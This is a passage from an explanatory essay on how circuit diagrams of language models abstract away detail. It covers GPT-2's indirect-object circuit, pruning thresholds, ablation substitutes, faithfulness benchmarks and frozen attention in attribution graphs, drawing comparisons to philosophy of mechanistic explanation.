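The same rule about 20 minutes could still explain a particular event. If a cell made no enzyme this morning, the reason may be that glucose ran low for only 5 minutes. Siegel and Craver distinguish explaining an event by its causes from explaining a regularity by its underlying mechanism. A rule can explain an event well even if it doesn't help explain the regularity.

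The two sides still disagree about why leaving detail out is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver accepts that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details, since an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy. Levy and Bechtel think the omission itself helps to explain the circuit, because removing the molecules shows that the delay doesn't depend on them. Michael Strevens's view that explanations should keep only what makes a difference is closer to theirs.

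Siegel and Craver also say, about models of memory, that a model giving only a mechanism's organization, without its specific parts, is a genuine explanation "however incomplete and unsatisfying it may be". Levy and Bechtel could hardly accept that phrase for the feed-forward loop, and Craver and Kaplan's own standard seems to support them here. If the question is why the response is delayed, the loop, its gate and the approximate rates include nearly everything relevant. The explanation looks incomplete only if one asks instead exactly how long the delay is, or how AraC activates a gene at all.

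Kohar objects that any phenomenon has unlimited contrasts, and it would be odd if each had its own mechanism. A car going at 90 km/h, for example, is going at 90 and not 88, at 90 and not 80, and at 90 and not standing still. Scientists use one model to answer many such questions. Kohar therefore proposes keeping a single mechanism for each phenomenon and bringing in contrasts only when someone asks why one thing happened and not another. The answer then names the parts that would have had to be different for the alternative to happen.

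This seems right, but published diagrams rarely come with the question they were drawn to answer, so readers may use them to explain contrasts for which they leave out relevant detail. Readers may also disagree about what they like about a diagram's simplicity. In *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, Clarke finds that philosophers who praise abstract explanations mean four different kinds of abstractness, and that they only appear to agree.

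### Why it works for the loop

The feed-forward loop has only three genes, so one can follow the whole process by hand and check what happens if an arrow is missing or the gate is different. That is how biologists know which features of the drawing the delay depends on.

They also know when the drawing no longer predicts the delay. The threshold must be below the steady level of Y, but not far below it. If it is above that level, the same arrows give no response, and if it is far below, the response is nearly immediate. Some small circuits behave less dependably. In *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) studied the bi-fan, in which two regulators each control the same two genes, and found that its behavior varied widely with the rates.

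Computer simulation can help show that a description includes enough. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, proposes simulating a mathematical model of the mechanism to see whether the listed factors are sufficient to produce the behavior. A successful simulation doesn't show that the cell works the same way, though, since other mechanisms might produce a similar curve.

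That requires tests on the cell itself, and the arabinose experiment was a particularly good one. CRP controls well over a hundred other genes, all of which the drawing omits. Mangan and colleagues measured the delay in living cells with everything else running, so they could see that the omitted parts didn't cancel it. The lactose comparison then linked the delay to the loop.

Circuits in neural networks should meet the same conditions, and the acronym figure meets them only in part. It has few boxes, but it covers a single prompt, so it doesn't show the range of inputs for which the same paths would produce an acronym. And because the tests on the original model froze the attention patterns, they didn't show whether the paths would have the same effects when the whole network could respond.

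## Dropping many small contributions

Language models have too many connections for anyone to check by hand, so researchers prune them with a program that scores each node or edge by how much it affects the output and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Researchers then often test the result by ablating everything else, which means replacing the values of the removed parts with substitutes. If the network still behaves roughly the same way, they treat the removed parts as dispensable.

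Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, write the goal as a search for the smallest subgraph $G'$ of the network $G$ that still does the task:

$$G^* = \arg\min_{G' \subseteq G} |G'| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(G') \le L(G) + \epsilon$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the task and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. Researchers set $\epsilon$, so they decide in advance how much of the behavior the circuit description may leave out.

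Researchers score individual edges because there are too many subgraphs to test. To score an edge exactly, they replace its value, rerun the network and record the change in the output. This takes one run per edge, so many researchers use gradients to estimate all the changes at once. Both methods measure the effect of removing one edge while the others stay in place, but pruning removes thousands of edges together.

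### Twenty-six attention heads

The best-known pruned circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

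Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, first finding heads that directly affected the logits, then heads that affected those, and so on, until they had identified 26 of the 144 heads. Some of these detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use this to steer attention away from "John". Three "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Two "negative" heads lower the correct name's logit, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes.

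The team tested the circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they ablated every attention head outside the circuit. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87 percent of its original value.

To test the circuit's completeness, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared how well each performed. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the performance of both should fall by similar amounts. It did when the researchers removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they used a search algorithm to find the most damaging sets of heads, the gap between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect they were trying to explain.

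The minimality test checks whether each head is needed. For each head, the team looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that removing this one as well changed the logit difference. All 26 passed with a change of at least 1 percent of the original logit difference, which is a low bar. One head passed because, after the team had removed the name movers and the negative heads, removing it lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

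A circuit with half as many heads was about as faithful as the full 26-head circuit. It lacked the negative heads and a group of backup heads, and removing whole classes of heads in the completeness test exposed these omissions. A good faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes all the heads that matter.

### What the last nodes add

Anthropic's attribution graphs need a different kind of score, because a feature can affect the output through many intermediate features. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. If a feature supplies 0.5 of the input to a second feature, which supplies 0.4 of the input to the output, that path has a strength of 0.2. With the rescaled edges in a matrix $A$, the sum over paths of every length is

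$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

By default, the program keeps just enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80 percent of the total influence on the output. It then keeps the edges that carry about 98 percent of the influence left in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues, who call these thresholds arbitrary, chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

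They show what different thresholds do to the graph for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

This completeness score measures roughly how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph. It is unrelated to the test on GPT-2.

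Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to the score, about 0.004 per node. Going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04, about 0.0004 per node. A researcher who wants a readable graph therefore has good reason to stop early. But the 181 nodes between the default graph of 55 and the largest graph of 236 together add 0.17, more than the 28 nodes before them.

The scores use absolute values, so a feature that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it. This stops the program from throwing out strong suppressors, but it also means the amount of influence removed doesn't show whether the discarded nodes cancel out or all push in the same direction.

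### Small terms with a large total

The difference can be big. In the earlier example with a logit difference of 4.0, three components contributed 3.2 and forty small ones contributed 0.02 each. If the signs of the small contributions were random, their total would typically be about

$$0.02 \times \sqrt{40} \approx 0.13$$

If 40 contributions of size 0.02 all have the same sign, their total has size $0.02 \times 40 = 0.8$. A program that scores components by size would give them the same scores if their signs were mixed.

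Dividing the network more finely makes this worse. If a researcher splits the forty components into 4,000 pieces of 0.0002 each, the typical total falls to about 0.013 with random signs but is still 0.8 with aligned signs. A threshold of 0.01 would keep all forty components but discard all 4,000 pieces, although the pieces together do the same thing as the components. So a threshold that works for attention heads may be far too strict for neurons.

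Training adjusts all the weights to make the right answer more likely, so the small contributions to a task may well favor the right answer on average.

The GPT-2 circuit diagram shows only attention heads, leaving out MLPs that mostly seem to matter little individually but matter a lot together. The 87 percent figure comes from ablating only heads, so it describes 26 heads with all twelve MLPs still running. When Wang and colleagues removed the MLPs one at a time, only the first seemed to play a big role. When they removed the other eleven together, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, and the model preferred the wrong name.

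Haider and colleagues reached a similar result with a method that learns what to prune at several scales, from whole layers to single neurons. Every MLP was essential for the indirect-object task. On another task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a later year, they could remove most of the MLPs without much loss. Many neurons inside supposedly important components were irrelevant, so coarse pruning can keep too much as well as too little.

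Small terms can also reverse an answer. Imagine a prompt on which the three large components contribute 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 to the logit difference, and each of the forty small ones contributes −0.02. The large terms add up to 0.5 and the small ones to −0.8. A diagram of only the three large components implies that the right answer is about 1.6 times as likely as the wrong one. The full logit difference is −0.3, which makes the wrong answer about 1.3 times as likely as the right one.

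An average faithfulness score can hide such failures completely. Suppose that 95 of 100 prompts are like the original example, where the circuit gives 3.2 and the model 4.0, and that the other five are like this one, where the circuit gives 0.5 and the model −0.3. The averages are 3.065 for the circuit and 3.785 for the model, so the circuit recovers 81 percent. Without the five failures it would recover 80 percent. The failures raise the score slightly because the circuit gives a higher value than the model on exactly the prompts that the model gets wrong.

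An incomplete circuit can still help predict a model's mistakes. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Inserting a sentence about John did not have this effect. This is decent evidence that the circuit captures something the model relies on. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do on the altered sentences.

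### Backup heads

Some parts score low because they do little until other parts are removed. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once and expected the model to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5 percent because other heads took over the copying. One of the two negative heads began to push toward the right name. The team added eight of the replacement heads to the circuit as "backup name movers", using a cutoff they call arbitrary.

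The name movers' measured importance depends on the test. The team had found them by measuring each head's direct effect on the output while holding the other heads fixed, so backup heads could not compensate. By that measure, the name movers were among the most important heads in the model. But when the rest of the network can react, removing all three lowers performance by 5 percent.

Leaving the backup heads out of the diagram is a reasonable abstraction for ordinary sentences, since they contribute little there. But predictions from that diagram about what happens when the name mover heads are removed will be badly wrong. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

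### AND, OR and sums

Two parts can also mask each other's effects while both are active. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the ways parts combine as AND gates, OR gates or "adders", which sum their inputs. They then compare two ways of testing a part. One runs the model on the original prompt but replaces the part's value with its value from an altered prompt. The other runs the model on the altered prompt but restores the part's original value.

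| How two parts combine | Replace one in a normal run | Restore one in an altered run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The effect disappears | Nothing changes |
| OR | Nothing changes | The effect returns |
| Adder | The effect weakens | The effect partly returns |

Most pruning methods use the first kind of test, in which both inputs to an OR gate look useless. A program that removes edges one by one will drop the first input and then keep the second, because the second is now needed. A program that estimates all the scores at once from gradients may drop both. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness has only one edge from each OR gate. Searching for small, faithful circuits therefore favors leaving out paths that the network is using.

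They propose running both tests and comparing the results. Edges that only the first test finds belong to AND gates, edges that only the second finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to adders. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that were all necessary.

Real components rarely switch cleanly on or off, so the gates are an idealization, like the AND gate in the gene circuit. They are still worth marking on a diagram, because the same three arrows in the feed-forward loop produced a delayed start with one gate and a delayed stop with another. Most circuit diagrams of language models show arrows but not how they combine.

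Sorting edges into gates also avoids a much larger search. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that components need not combine linearly, so a complete causal account requires testing every subset. There are about 67 million subsets for 26 heads, and testing them all is infeasible for a whole network.

### Features that are switched off

An inactive feature has zero activation, so its outgoing edges in an attribution graph are also zero, however large their weights. Ameisen and colleagues leave inactive features out of the graph by default.

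Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, but sometimes the explanation depends on one of them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, researchers found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. If someone asks about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because those features are off. A graph for that prompt could show why the model outputs "basketball" rather than "baseball", but it would omit much of the reason the model answers at all.

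The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about known people with prompts about invented ones, such as "Michael Batkin", and examining every feature active in at least one of the two. This works if a researcher has an idea of what to compare. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive features to search. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for ones that a single ablation would switch on, which might also help find backups.

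### Faithfulness at different sizes

A single faithfulness figure describes a circuit of one size, and a researcher can usually raise it by keeping more edges. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. They define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ as

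$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full network.

They then compute two areas, with $C_k$ standing for the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

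A circuit scores well on CPR if it does the task well, and on CMD if it behaves like the full network, so the two metrics can conflict. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) notes that choosing the edges with the highest positive scores gives a better-performing circuit, but leaves out parts that matter because they work against the answer. In GPT-2, removing the two negative heads raises the circuit's logit difference to 4.07, above the full model's 3.56.

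On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the best methods in MIB get a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03, where 0 is perfect and randomly chosen edges get 0.75. The hardest case is a set of grade-school science questions, on which the best method gets 0.18 with the larger Llama-3.1 8B.

Scoring each edge exactly did not always give the best result. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5, another small model, exact scoring had a CMD of 0.49, while the best gradient estimates had 0.01 or 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ran the exact method, which is slow, on fewer examples. They also warn that scoring edges separately may not predict what happens when many are removed at once. A method that considers many edges together did not get the best score either.

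The low CMD figures are weak evidence about small circuits, which are the ones people draw. Both areas use a linear scale, so all circuits with up to 2 percent of the edges make up only a fiftieth of the range. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 2 percent and matched the network perfectly from 5 percent on would have a CMD of about 0.03, as good as the leading methods on GPT-2.

CPR has the same problem, and it can also exceed 1, the value for a circuit that matches the network at every size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports many values above 1 and some above 3. Such circuits produce a far stronger preference for the right answer than the model does. They may help locate the parts that support an answer, but they are poor descriptions of how the model arrives at its actual preference.

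By September 2026 the top average CPR on the MIB leaderboard had reached 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The top method, from *Matryoshka Attribution*, learns a single ranking of components by training on circuits of randomly chosen sizes. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the metric lets very high faithfulness at some sizes make up for poor faithfulness at others, and that large circuits dominate the result. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25, because a circuit that contains every component works.

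Compactness, a proposed measure, uses a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits much more weight. It records only whether the circuit prefers the right answer, not how strongly, so it can't distinguish a preference of 3.2 from one of 4.0. It also gives a circuit credit for being right on a prompt that the model gets wrong.

Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers ablate the parts left out of a circuit, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found for the indirect-object circuit and others.

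### Would another sample give the same circuit?

Pruning also depends on the prompts used to score the edges. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored the same edges on ten samples from the same task. Scores were positive in some samples and negative in others for 9.1 percent of edges on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, and for 6.5 percent on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5. Most edges kept their sign, but a circuit drawn from one sample may well include some edges whose scores have the opposite sign in another.

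One response is to keep only the edges whose scores are consistent. Arad and colleagues suggest that this may make circuits behave more like the whole model. But in the validation results of Nikankin and colleagues, the filter used alone improved CPR, which measures how well the circuit performs the task, in all six combinations of model and task, and worsened CMD, which measures how far the circuit's behavior is from the model's, in four of them. On the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.28. This suggests that the weak and inconsistent edges together contributed to the models' behavior.

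Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the usual step-by-step selection of edges with an algorithm that finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. The algorithm was much better at maximizing the total, but its circuits were not much more faithful. The researchers think this is because the scores don't reflect how important the edges are. Even perfect scores for single edges might not be enough, because an edge's importance can depend on which others remain.

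## What is put in place of the removed parts

A circuit diagram can leave out the parts of the network that researchers removed, but running the circuit requires a value for every part, including those. Whatever values the researchers choose, the result describes an imaginary network, much as an equation with no friction term describes a frictionless block.

### A component that always outputs 5

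Suppose a component outputs 5 on every prompt in some task. A later neuron adds this 5 to a signal from the circuit, which is 2 if a name has appeared twice and 0 if it hasn't. The neuron activates only when the total is above 6. In the intact network the totals are 7 and 5, so the neuron activates only for repeated names.

Zero ablation replaces the 5 with 0. The totals become 2 and 0, the neuron never activates, and the model fails the task. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different prompt. Both values are 5, so nothing changes.

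| Substitute | Value used here | Imaginary network it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The component outputs nothing |
| Mean | 5 | The component gives its average output whatever the prompt |
| Resample | 5 | The component responds to one prompt while the circuit responds to another |

A researcher who uses zero ablation would include the component in the circuit, while one who uses either of the others would leave it out. Zero ablation shows that the neuron doesn't work without the 5, and the other two methods show that the 5 carries no information about the prompt. The circuit still receives its 5 under mean ablation, so that result doesn't show that the component does nothing. Mean ablation replaces every removed part with a constant, and circuit diagrams don't show these constants.

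Niels and Iván, writing on the forum LessWrong, describe a case where one part performs a task perfectly by itself and two others always output −1 and +1, which cancel out. Zero-ablating either of those two ruins the result, so each seems necessary, but removing both changes nothing.

### When the substitute is harmless

Zero is a reasonable substitute for a part that is usually inactive, such as a transcoder feature, but an arbitrary one for an attention head. Li and Subramani (2026) note in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model's components.

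The mean can also be a value that a component never produces. If one outputs 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the other half, its mean is 5. A later neuron that activates when this output is above 7 will respond to the mean as if the component had output 0, and one that activates when it is above 3 will respond as if the component had output 10. The mean is harmless if later components only add it to other values, or if the component's output hardly varies.

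Resampling uses only values that the part actually produces, but it can combine values that never occur together. One head's output may come from a sentence about Mary and John while another's comes from a sentence about Gary and Nora. This is harmless if the circuit doesn't depend on the resampled heads, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

Mean ablation also requires a choice of prompts to average over. For the indirect-object circuit, Wang and colleagues used sentences with the same templates but three different names, so that no name was repeated. Averaging over these sentences preserves the information that a name should come next but removes most of the information about which name.

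In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name. In Craver and Kaplan's terms, the choice of substitute helps to set the contrast. Averages over the name sentences suit the question of why the model writes "Mary" rather than another name, while zeros also address why it writes a name at all. An average over ordinary text might suit that second question better than zeros, because it is less arbitrary.

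### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same ablation method. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, which originally scored 87 percent, varying one choice at a time.

Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit left out. Replacing single edges gave much higher scores than replacing whole nodes. Replacing a node sends the substitute to every later part, while replacing an edge sends it to only one. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100 percent and others below zero, which means that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one.

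Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as edges at particular token positions, so testing edges at those positions fits their hypothesis best. The median score in that test was well over 100 percent.

A circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89 percent. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75 and 200 percent, which average to about 138 percent. On the real circuit, Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores by averaging the percentages, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages, which hides this variation.

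An experiment by Miller and colleagues suggests that circuits are not merely products of the test. They compiled tiny transformers from known programs instead of training them. One program calculates the share of characters so far that are the letter x. An edge in it carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Like the component that always outputs 5, this edge is necessary under zero ablation and unnecessary under resampling.

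Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one but searched for it with resampling, and their algorithms failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the correct circuit, all three algorithms found it perfectly. Which circuit is correct therefore has a definite answer for each substitute, but readers can't tell which answer a paper was looking for unless it names the substitute.

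### How much the choice matters in newer work

Sometimes the choice of replacement values makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies models that are given sums whose answers are one too high and continue the pattern. Ablating the heads that add the extra one made the model return to ordinary addition. Accuracy fell to 0 percent on the altered sums and rose to 100 percent on normal sums, whether the replacement values were zeros, means or values specific to each prompt.

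Li and Subramani found strong agreement between zero and mean ablation on a larger scale, across five models and six tasks. When they removed circuits made of whole heads and MLPs, the drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they had found the circuit.

But they were removing the circuit, whereas a faithfulness test removes everything else. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits that work when the removed edges carry values from an altered prompt. When those edges carried mean values instead, two circuits for a task involving Python documentation scored 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in another model still scored 0.92. Circuits that still worked with different replacement values generally kept most of the network, which is consistent with the choice of values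 mattering more as researchers replace more edges. The small circuits that people draw therefore seem especially sensitive to that choice.

The method for finding a circuit can affect the result even more than the substitute does. Li and Subramani used two methods on the same tasks, and the resulting circuits shared 23 percent of the heads and MLPs that appeared in either. Circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks shared 56 percent.

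Mean ablation is still common, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) includes it in its definition of how a circuit runs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) defend it in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They train models with almost all weights set to zero, then look for the smallest circuit that does a task, freezing the removed nodes at their average over the training text. One circuit, which closes a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

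Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, requires that any supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it had during training. In early results, Gao and colleagues found this requirement much harder to meet than mean ablation, so variation in some of the removed nodes probably still affected the output. They argue that this weakness of mean ablation is tolerable because unnatural values should harm a circuit much more often than they help it. That is plausible, but the GPT-2 scores above 100 percent are a reason for caution. Gao and colleagues also adjust the scale and offset of the circuit's final logits after pruning, which a diagram of 12 nodes doesn't show, and they are unsure whether this adjustment is principled.

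Another proposal, optimal ablation, replaces a part's output with the constant that harms the model's performance least. This avoids treating the harm done by an arbitrary zero as evidence that the part matters, but it describes an imaginary network in which the removed parts have unusually favorable values. For the component that always outputs 5, the best constant is again 5 or close to it.

Other researchers have studied when substitutes mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push a network's activity outside its normal range, and that whether this does harm depends on how later parts respond. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates test cases by giving a real model extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. Since the model's normal computation stays the same, the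 researchers know which interventions are misleading and can score methods for detecting them. Detecting misleading interventions seems more useful than trying to keep all activity normal, because much abnormal activity does no harm.

### Holding attention still

Attribution graphs also use frozen attention patterns and scaling factors as substitutes. These are exactly right for the prompt they came from, but they stay the same even when a researcher changes something that would normally affect them.

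The scaling factors come from normalization. In a simple version, the model divides a vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher doubles the first number, the new vector (6, 4) has length 7.2 and becomes about (0.83, 0.55). If the length is frozen at 5, the new vector becomes (1.2, 0.8) instead, so the increase in the first number is too large and the second number doesn't decrease.

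Freezing attention hides more. A head calculates a score for how much position $i$ should attend to position $j$:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of learned weights. Softmax turns the scores into the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$. An attribution graph takes these attention weights as given, so it shows what information moved between positions but not why the head moved it. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this makes their graphs "essentially useless", and they describe two.

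In the first example, the prompt has one sentence about visiting Aunt Sally and a second, about feeling sad, that breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier word to "say Sally" features and the output. It shows that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text, but not why the model chose it over other words in the text, such as "visiting" or "sad". The graph leaves out the decisive step, in which some attention heads attended to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". Older methods could explain this behavior in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method might be a step backward here.

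The second prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. The model answers B. In the graph for this prompt, the answer traces back to the letter B and to a feature active on the tokens after it, but the step that picks 1945 over the other years is missing. The researchers investigated further and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role.

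### Adding attention to the graphs

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to explain the scores. If each residual stream vector is a sum of features, multiplying out the formula gives one term for every pair of features:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n f_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_n + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

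The $f_m$ are the feature contributions at position $i$ and the $g_n$ those at position $j$. With 100 features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph to find out which scores need explaining.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that an early group of heads marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", later heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers prevented these later heads from matching the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names. On the multiple-choice prompt, the heads attend to features that mark an answer as correct, and attend more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.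 The team could not fully trace how the model determines that 1945 is correct.

Freezing can also hide what distinguishes two answers. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, rather generic features on the word "banana" have strong edges to the features behind the answer. The two cases differ mainly in which heads carry the information. One set attends to "banana" when the color matches and another when it doesn't. The original graphs added up all the heads on an edge, so they couldn't show which heads were involved.

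To separate the heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with features trained on the residual stream at every layer. As a result, influence through the MLPs can no longer be calculated by simple multiplication, and the new graphs may be harder to interpret or more specific to one prompt.

A list of the feature pairs behind an attention score explains that score but not the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of other positions. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets 88 percent of the attention. If the second score rises to 2, the first position's share falls to 50 percent, although its own score hasn't changed. The list for the first score would be the same in both cases.

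Other teams replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) uses this approach to trace "Aunt Sally" repetition in a two-layer model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* provides graphs of this type for Qwen3-1.7B, which include attention features as nodes and show the feature pairs behind each one. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into readable parts and reports how much of each score they leave unexplained.

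*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training it further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Accounting for 90 percent of the influence between features then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in ordinary GPT-2. However, this simpler explanation describes the retrained model and may not hold for the original.

Freezing is still used. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, treats attention as constant and leaves for future work the question of why the model attends where it does.

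### True of one prompt

A graph made with frozen attention can still be true. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads had the attention weights that were frozen, and given those weights, information about "Sally" reached the output along the edges shown. A researcher who claims only this is abstracting by leaving out the cause of the attention pattern.

The same graph becomes false when someone uses it to predict what would happen on a changed prompt. If we replaced the first "Aunt" with "Neighbor", the frozen attention weights would still carry "Sally" to the output, but the real model would calculate new weights, and "Sally" would no longer be the name of an aunt. Ameisen and colleagues compare their frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges from it farther away. They state that attention is fixed, so a reader who knowingly uses the graph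 for such predictions is idealizing, while one who overlooks the condition is making an error.

Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to stop it from repeating "Sally", probably because other heads compensated for the changed ones. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. Tests with frozen attention, like those on the acronym figure, can therefore make a few parts look more decisive than they are when the model runs normally.

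Explaining a head's attention on individual prompts can also suggest a broader rule than the head follows. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". On individual examples, the feature pairs behind its attention suggested a rule that covered every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

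## Error terms: activity the features do not reproduce

Besides attention, an attribution graph holds fixed the part of each MLP's output that the features fail to reproduce. For any MLP on any token,

$$y = \sum_i a_i d_i + e$$

Here $y$ is the MLP's actual output, $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is the vector that the feature adds when its activation is 1, and $e$ is the error. If the actual output is (3, 4) and the features add up to (3, 3), the error is (0, 1). This equation is always true, like the one with the remainder $r$ for the 43 components, because researchers get $e$ by subtracting the features' total from $y$.

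### Why there is any error

The two penalties in a cross-layer transcoder's training pull against each other, and training minimizes their sum:

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \tanh(c\,\|D_i\|\,a_i)$$

The first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes active features. $D_i$ contains everything feature $i$ writes to the various layers, and $c$ sets how quickly the second penalty rises. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature is penalized hardly more than a moderately active one.

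Raising $\lambda$ reduces the number of active features but increases the error. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an average in the low hundreds of active features per token because this gave readable graphs, so some of the error results from keeping the graphs readable. Some also arises because even millions of features are too few to cover every concept the model may represent.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average error of about 11.5 percent. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, three times as many, and more of them were active on each token, but its error was 21.7 percent.

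An error can be longer, relative to the original vector, than such percentages suggest. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) divides the average squared length of the error by the average squared length of the original vector. By that measure, the error in the example is 1/25, or 4 percent, although it is a fifth as long as the output. If Ameisen and colleagues normalized their figures the same way, an error of 11.5 percent is typically about a third as long as the MLP's output, and one of 21.7 percent is nearly half as long.

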